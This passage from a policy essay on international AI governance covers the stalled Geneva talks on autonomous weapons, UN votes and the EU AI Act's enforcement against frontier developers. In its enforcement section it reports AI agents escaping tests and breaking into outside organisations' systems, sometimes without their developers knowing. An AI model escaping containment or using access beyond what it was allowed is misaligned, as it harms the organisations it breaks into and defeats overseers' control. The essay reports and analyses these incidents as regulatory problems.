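Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have recently led the push for a treaty. A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft by August 2026. Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members. During the November conference, the coalition raised its count of states supporting a binding instrument to 98 (*98 States support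 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Russia and the United States have been the most prominent opponents. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting, also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. But it says European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were ready to accept one, so the positions of Britain, France and Germany are unclear. A government can prefer guidelines and still be willing to sign a protocol if everyone else does.

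China appears among the states willing to support a protocol, but its support may commit it to little. In 2018 it proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that required, among other things, that they be impossible to switch off once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a ban limited to it would exclude nearly everything now in development.

### How one state delays the rest

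Under the CCW's consensus rule, a state that opposes a treaty can hold it up at several points. The first comes before any discussion of weapons, when the members must adopt an agenda and confirm their rules of procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that at the 2024 annual meeting, Russia would confirm the rules only if the others restricted how observers could participate. The delegates had to meet informally. A year later, they used a shortened format and skipped the general debate, and the annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

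Members must also agree on a mandate, which sets out what the experts must produce and by when. At the CCW's five-yearly review conference in 2021, a majority wanted steps towards new law. Russia, the United States and others objected, so the conference sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule.

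In 2023 the members gave the experts until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had just called for a finished treaty by 2026. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suspected that the mandate was made so long to keep the work away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The campaigners were guessing at the motive, but the mandate did give doubtful governments a reason to wait for the experts.

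Drafting gives states more chances to delay. The experts treated no part of the text as agreed by consensus until all of it was, so a delegation could accept a paragraph in March and reopen it in September. In September 2025 a cross-regional group of states declared the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, but the experts continued for another year. RBC-Ukraine reports that at their last session American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

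The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chairman told a later meeting, according to a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch called the report significantly watered down in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Before the adoption, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus, but on a "clear understanding" about the set of elements that it wanted on record, according to another UN transcript. A state can therefore join a consensus while recording its own reading of the text, which it can raise again at the next meeting.

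In the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, delay favoured the weaker side because strong states had promised quick victories. In the Geneva talks, delay favoured Russia and the other states that wanted no new law, because only the supporters of a treaty had a deadline. Armies could keep developing the weapons while the talks continued, so these states got what they wanted each year and had to do little more than keep sending diplomats.

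### The review conference of November 2026

Delegations arrived in Geneva on 16 November with two timetables to consider. The seven leading states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and this affects his judgements more than his dates and numbers.

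Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The conference ended after all-night talks, shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said only that some delegations had objected to the word.

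Press reports that the talks continue until 2028 are correct, but the mandate changed slightly. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself. They may also recommend that it become a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed this possibility when she called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

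The ICRC's reading seems closer to the practical effect. Any member can refuse a protocol in 2028 as easily as Russia refused a verb in 2026, and can slow the drafting until then. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had stalled deliberately, whereas the Americans had looked for a statement that everyone could accept. But the United States did not want binding rules either, and it could be helpful as long as Russia was willing to take the blame for blocking them.

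Nakamitsu was disappointed that the procedural disputes had also prevented the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the convention's existing rules, at a time of rising civilian casualties. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference's president over the exclusion of several non-member states, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account that also draws on the Guardian.

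### Votes and declarations outside Geneva

Supporters of a treaty have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The full Assembly then votes on the resolution later in the year, with slightly different totals.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
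|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The most important change was by the United States, which voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 under President Biden and against the next two under President Trump. India moved the other way, from voting against in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. Israel abstained in the first two years, then voted against.

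The vote totals hardly changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. The first mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second set up informal talks in New York, open to states outside the CCW. The resolution of October 2026 called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Keeping 163 votes for a stronger text is a modest success for its sponsors.

But the 163 governments that voted in favour do not necessarily all want a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Campaigners themselves counted 98 states in favour of a binding one. Some of the difference arises because many UN members do not belong to the CCW and had no occasion to state a position in Geneva. The rest probably consists of governments that support talks but would rather not say what the talks should produce. The majority is about two and a half times the tipping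 point in Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of norms, but it does not include two of the states whose armies matter most.

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence, and produce voluntary declarations. Their organisers hoped that governments unwilling to accept a treaty would at least agree on good practice. At the first summit, in The Hague, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not.

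The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not, even though a voluntary text was supposed to be easier for great powers to accept than a treaty. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals do not. Many other countries present also did not sign, which suggests that great-power rivalry was not the only problem. Military AI was also absent from the Bridgetown summit on AI safety that November, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

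### What armies and AI companies have done

Armies have adopted more autonomy since the talks began. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* considers these weapons already a reality and their use widespread and growing. Activists in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) are more cautious, saying that forces have used drones that strike independently in some conflicts, but not yet on a large scale. Outsiders often cannot tell how widely such weapons are used, because footage of a drone hitting a truck does not show whether anyone was steering the drone.

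Radio jamming gives armies a strong reason to want autonomous weapons, because a remotely piloted drone is useless once it loses contact with its pilot, while an autonomous one can carry on. In Ukraine, operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand, RBC-Ukraine reports. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators while people continue to decide on strikes. Yet Ukraine supports a new protocol on autonomous weapons, or is at least ready to accept one. A government can support a protocol in Geneva and develop the technology at home without an obvious contradiction, provided the rules allow what its forces need.

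Antena 3 says that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If officers approved those strikes, the weapons fell outside the draft's definition, however little time they had. The requirement that the Americans and Russians removed in September would have covered this practice more directly. That deletion is perhaps the best evidence that the talks matter to armies, since delegations do not usually spend fifteen hours weakening a text they expect everyone to ignore.

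The draft rules from the Geneva talks do not show that any army changed what it does. The talks did not prompt the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force and is sometimes cited as an example of restraint. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, before the talks began. It would be persuasive evidence if an army cancelled a weapon or added a human check and gave the draft rules as its reason, and more persuasive if that army had previously wanted the weapon.

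Google and OpenAI both relaxed their rules on military use while the UN General Assembly was passing resolutions on autonomous weapons by overwhelming majorities. Google promised in 2018, after its staff protested, not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. This technical objection would presumably weaken as the models improved. Years of public argument about killer robots may have made the refusal easier to explain to customers and staff, but Anthropic was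 defending its own contract terms, and no treaty obliged it to do so.

### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves, as Canada did. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots compared its own situation with the origins of the landmine and cluster-munition treaties as early as 2021. Supporters could also use the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, and the Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

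Speed is one advantage of this route. States signed the landmine treaty fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation. In Geneva, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states could agree a treaty in fifteen months, and rejected an American suggestion of spending five years on the mandate. A smaller group could also write stricter rules, since it would not need to satisfy the state most opposed to them.

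Such a treaty might affect companies even in countries that don't join it. In 2008 over a hundred states adopted a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States did not join, but in 2016 the American company Textron stopped making its cluster bomb, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. Outrage at Saudi Arabia's use of the weapons in Yemen was a major reason, but the treaty had helped to make them disreputable, and many investors had already refused to invest in companies that made them. Textron is a closer parallel to an AI developer than any army is, because it gave up a product when buyers and approval for sales became too hard to get.

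A credible plan to leave might also help inside the CCW, where Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to agree a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the forum. But the threat has limited force against Russia, because Russia's alternative to an agreement, in Habeeb's terms, is to have no new rules, which is also the result it prefers. It should work better on governments that dislike binding law but would want to help write it if others went ahead.

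Critics of a treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks reply that it would bind the states that least need restraint. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, and there is little evidence that it has led anyone to dismantle a warhead. Russia, Israel and the United States could ignore a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way. Some governments would then consider the matter settled and put less effort into the Geneva talks, the only forum where the major military powers have to listen.

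Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, whereas a drone that needs a pilot may no longer need one after a software update. Generals in the 1990s could usually manage without anti-personnel mines, but commanders today are much less likely to think they can do without a weapon that still works when its signals are jammed. A ban also may not hold if it binds only one side of a dangerous border, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show.

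The critics are probably right about the major armies but too pessimistic about suppliers. A treaty can influence suppliers if enough of their customers join. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all accepted the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which gave those treaties influence in the arms market. The Guardian reports that the same four countries oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. If they stayed out of a treaty, an AI company could sell to most of the world's large defence ministries, none of which would be bound by it. If they joined, their ministries could refuse any system in which a model makes the decision to fire, and a developer that wanted their contracts would have to supply something else.

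## The European Union's rules as a condition of market access

The European Union is the largest economy without a frontier developer. Its 27 members have about 450 million inhabitants and produce roughly a sixth of the world's output. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for anyone who sells a general-purpose AI model there, wherever they trained it.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how such rules spread in "The Brussels Effect", a 2012 article that she later expanded into a book. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules. If making two versions of its product costs more than following the stricter rules everywhere, it will sell the European version everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure effect, other governments copy the law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their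 local competitors to face the same costs.

The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Many companies rebuilt their systems for collecting and storing personal data to comply, and then had little reason to keep systems with weaker protections for customers elsewhere.

Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels effect. The market must be large, regulators must be able to enforce the rules, and legislators must want strict ones. The regulated activity must also be hard to move elsewhere, and the product must be costly to vary from one market to another.

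### What a developer must do to sell in Europe

The Act's basic duties apply to every company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, which the Act calls a provider. A provider must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. Providers of these models must evaluate them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission, the EU's executive, is concerned about harms including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of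 control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A developer that publishes its model's weights is exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk.

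These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and in this respect the Act is more like food-hygiene law than medicine licensing.

The Act states the duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, with more detail on how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Under it, a developer writes a framework for finding and handling serious risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines based on how serious the incident is.

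Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

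A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Schwab and colleagues point out that signatories can use the code as evidence of compliance, but the Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow official European standards, and nobody has yet completed such a standard for general-purpose models. The code has the most detailed rules for frontier models in their sample, but it binds only the companies that chose to sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so their signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed their behaviour.

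### Size, capacity, will and location

The European market is probably large enough for AI developers to accept the EU's current requirements in order to sell there, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all continue to do. But there are few reliable figures for what their models earn in Europe, so it is hard to say how many more requirements they would accept before the cost of complying and the business lost to rivals exceeded that revenue.

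The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is more doubtful. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants to hire 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that the EU draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the office has nowhere near enough staff. Some of the companies it supervises employ thousands of people who know their models far better than any inspector could.

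The Commission has also had trouble getting access to the models. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, while OpenAI volunteered its own cyber model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it has no legal power over developers and relies on their agreement. The Commission could not enforce the Act at the time. It can now order an evaluation, but an EU official told the news agency AFP that the problem could recur, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. American export controls, which a European regulator cannot overrule, had added months to the wait.

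The political will to regulate has weakened since 2024. The EU has postponed part of the Act and shelved a separate proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for damage. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament call these omissions "legislative gaps".

The AI Act only partly meets Bradford's condition about location. Consumers won't emigrate to avoid a European product rule, as an investment fund might, and the Act reaches developers through consumers because it applies to any model on sale in the EU. But developers can train and test their models anywhere, and the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

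### Whether Europe can get a different model

The condition about varying the product matters most for people outside Europe, and researchers disagree about it. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than privacy compliance was. A developer can use the same trained model everywhere, so it builds the expensive part only once, and prepare full documents for European customers and minimal ones for everyone else. Iradukunda (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the code of practice, whose safety measures concern the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so companies that sign the code should end up applying it worldwide.

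Both are plausible because they describe different duties. A developer can easily limit a summary of training data or a notice to users to Europe. It can also use a customer's location to decide whether to switch off a feature or add a filter, without changing the trained model. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon is harder to limit to Europe, because a second, less cautious version would need its own training and testing, and few customers would pay for it. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be the exception for this reason, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence how developers build them.

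Developers can also release a model later in the EU than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to some 180 countries in May 2023 and to the EU two months later. Americans benefit from a European testing duty if the developer tests the model before releasing it anywhere, but they get an untested version if the developer releases it in the United States first and does the European work afterwards. The Brussels effect on frontier models is therefore likely to be strongest when developers want to launch worldwide on the same day.

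### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict a model's sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) and other reports. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

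The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August, when it sent two sets of requests for information. It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these companies had neither published full summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

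Lawyers' accounts differ on the date of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv reported them on the 26th. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies have a legal duty to answer these first requests, but according to Euractiv, the Commission can fine them for not answering only after it has sent a second request.

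By then the AI Office had a more urgent concern, which was AI models breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, AI models acting with little supervision, had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to a Reuters report summarised in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In September Google disclosed a similar incident involving three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

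These reports did not give the Commission complete information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

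In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or announced a formal investigation.

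Any case would raise the question of whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Benifei and his colleagues say it does not. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Act's wording partly supports both sides. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but also requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development. The Commission would probably have a stronger case about a model already on sale than about one that had never been released.

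The Commission would also need time. It opened its first investigations under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, in March 2024 and imposed its first fines thirteen months later. A case against OpenAI that began in January 2027 and took as long would end in early 2028, by which time the company would probably have replaced the models concerned more than once. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

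### What a fine and a delay would cost

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be about $2.1 billion. A Reuters source put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, which would make its maximum fine about $1.95 billion.

These figures project recent sales over a whole year, but the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue had only passed $20 billion in 2025, so a fine in December 2026 would probably have been no more than about $600 million.

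A developer deciding whether to postpone a release until it is sure of complying would compare the fine with the sales it would lose by waiting. For a developer with $70 billion in revenue, assume that Europe provides a fifth of that revenue and that offering only the old model reduces sales by a tenth in the places affected.

| What happens | Revenue lost per month | Time until the loss equals a $2.1 billion fine |
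|---|---|---|
| The new model is late in Europe | $117 million | 18 months |
| The new model is late everywhere | $583 million | 3.6 months |
| The developer loses all European sales | $1.17 billion | 1.8 months |

If the maximum fine were certain, the developer would rather hold the model back from Europe for a year than break the rules. But if the developer thought the fine had a one-in-ten chance, the expected cost would be $210 million, less than it would lose in sales from a two-month European delay. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of a fine, because a fine comes entirely out of profit, while losing sales also saves the cost of serving those customers.

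Losing the European market for two months would cost more than the largest possible fine, so the power to restrict sales is a stronger threat than the power to fine. Emmanuel Macron's proposal to tie market access to a pledge relies on the same threat. But a developer could reasonably doubt that the Commission would cut off European users over a late safety report.

### Who has used delay

The Act also sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

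Much of the public pressure for this postponement came from Europeans. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The Swedish prime minister also wanted a pause, as did Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. In November the German and French governments backed a one-year delay. American technology companies and the US government also pressed for lighter rules, but European companies had their own reasons, since they would have to comply whenever they built or used such systems.

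European standards bodies had fallen behind on the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and the Commission's main argument was that the duties would have started before those standards were ready. More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the wider package of digital changes as a retreat from fundamental rights. Their complaint about incentives was reasonable, because a company that dislikes a rule can gain from delays to its standard, and companies supply many of the experts who write standards.

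The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. But Schwab and colleagues note that it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, which the Commission could have used to extend the code to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. A weaker actor can delay its own rules as well as a stronger actor's products, and the EU delayed some of its rules largely at the request of its own industry.

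Developers have repeatedly released products late in Europe or withheld them. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models able to process images from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licences for its Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4 then excluded companies based there.

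Few of the documented cases concern the AI Act. Ireland's privacy regulator delayed Bard because Google had not supplied enough information about its handling of personal data. Meta's dispute was largely about whether it could train models on Europeans' posts. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then returned with an age check and clearer privacy information. In the month ChatGPT returned, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, but said the Italian ban was not the reason.

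These cases show that a European regulator can delay a product and get it changed, at least for European users. They don't show that anyone delayed the training of a frontier model. Meta's withholding of models also makes developers' threats to leave Europe more credible, although its models were not the best available and Europeans could use others.

### American pressure on European rules

The US government can respond to a European fine with trade measures that cost the EU more than the fine costs the company. In the spring of 2025, American diplomats wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to softer digital rules.

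The threats then became more specific. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that might face restrictions in America, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

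The Google fine shows that the pressure has not stopped European enforcement altogether. It is harder to judge whether it has slowed enforcement of the AI Act, because a small office with new powers and an untested legal theory might well have taken four months to reach this stage without any threats. Better evidence would be a case that the AI Office's staff wanted to open and the Commission's leadership blocked for fear of tariffs, but outsiders would rarely learn of one.

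Comparing a fine with lost sales also leaves out what retaliatory tariffs could cost Europe. A $2 billion fine might lead to tariffs that cost European carmakers, who had no part in the dispute, more than $2 billion. The EU can absorb such a loss better than Kenya or Peru could, which is a reason to doubt that smaller markets could impose similar conditions on market access on their own.

### Whether other countries copy the Act

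Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions is a useful test of the de jure effect. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in June and July 2026. They recorded every provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted who had to do what, and with what legal force. They also recorded where a completed search had found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results.

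The 101 documents contained 382 provisions, of which only 85 were binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none, including France and Germany if EU law is not counted. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI were in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU binds developers in this way, so the South Korean duty is evidently a borderline case. No provider elsewhere in the sample had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

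Other governments have copied the Act's approach to high-risk uses more readily than its approach to general-purpose models. Only the EU and South Korea use a computing threshold. South Korea's is ten times higher and adds two further tests, so a model between the two thresholds is classed as posing systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean category. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would place demanding duties on providers, but none has passed. One Chilean expert described the Chilean government's bill as closely modelled on the EU Act, and said that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. The Chilean administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

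Other countries may also be slow to copy the EU's Act because its de facto effect reduces their need to. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own for these models, which an expert reviewer attributed to reliance on the Act's reach. If Swiss users already get a model that the developer has tested for Europe, the Swiss parliament gains little from passing a similar law.

The counts probably overstate the EU's influence, because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act. They also do not measure compliance. A Japanese interviewee said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though the sample contains no binding rules from Japan. Still, the evidence is fairly clear that two years after the EU adopted the Act, other jurisdictions had widely copied its vocabulary but hardly any of its duties on frontier developers.

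### Regulating the companies that use AI

A government can also regulate AI without copying the Act or confronting a developer. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish developer states, where companies build the main models, from deployer states, whose businesses adapt those models to particular tasks. A hospital in Nairobi that uses an American model is a deployer. Kenyan officials can inspect it and Kenyan courts can fine it without help from the US government.

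Hacker and colleagues expect deployers to be easier to regulate for several reasons. There are many deployers, so no single company has the power to resist. Deployers that follow the rules want the authorities to catch competitors that do not, and may sue those competitors themselves. Regulators also have a better chance of hiring people who understand these businesses, because fewer very rich employers compete for them. The argument depends on a competitive market, and Hacker and colleagues advise governments to prevent concentration among deployers before anything else.

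Schwab and colleagues' findings give some support to this. Financial supervisors in Britain, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have issued guidance on AI to firms they already oversee, and a bank that ignores its supervisor may risk its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that chatbots on commercial websites identify themselves as AI. An expert on Chilean regulation said that companies initially resisted but that the chatbots now do so. This happened while Chile's AI bill was stuck in the legislature.

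But many people use a frontier model directly through the developer's app, with no local company in between. Rules for deployers also cannot prevent harm that happens before deployment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no bank or hospital had deployed them, so even perfect Kenyan or Chilean rules for business users would not have helped. Financial supervisors have a similar problem because their reporting rules apply to events such as fraud or a service failure, which a dangerous model may not cause.

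Hacker and his co-authors accept that rules for deployers cannot deal with every risk, and that only a few jurisdictions can enforce their laws on developers abroad. They recommend that the others form coalitions in the bodies that write technical standards, where each country's national organisation usually has one vote. Because the AI Act gives legal weight to approved European standards, a small state could influence the conditions for selling in Europe even without a large market of its own. Its vote would matter most in international bodies whose standards Europe later adopted. It would need engineers who could follow a committee's work for years, and the developers can send far more engineers than it can.

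## The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in the chip supply chain

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan might be able to threaten a developer's supply of chips, whereas the European Union can threaten its sales. Each of the four is home to companies that chipmakers can hardly replace. None of them has a frontier developer, but every American frontier developer depends on all four.

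### Weaponised interdependence

A state can turn trade into power by controlling a large market or by selling something its customers can't buy elsewhere. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a third way, which depends on a state's position in a network.

Newcomers to a network, such as banks or companies, tend to connect to the members that already have the most ties, because this gives them the most partners at the lowest cost. Business therefore concentrates in a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries. Leaving a hub is hard because a rival hub is of little use until many others move to it too.

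Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways to use a hub. In the "panopticon effect", a government collects information that passes through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it stops others from using the hub or penalises them for doing so. The United States and its European allies did both with SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send each other payment messages.

To use its authority over a hub, a government needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information, but had no comparable legal means to cut other countries off the internet. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the concept in terms of bargaining advantage, so a threat counts even if nobody carries it out.

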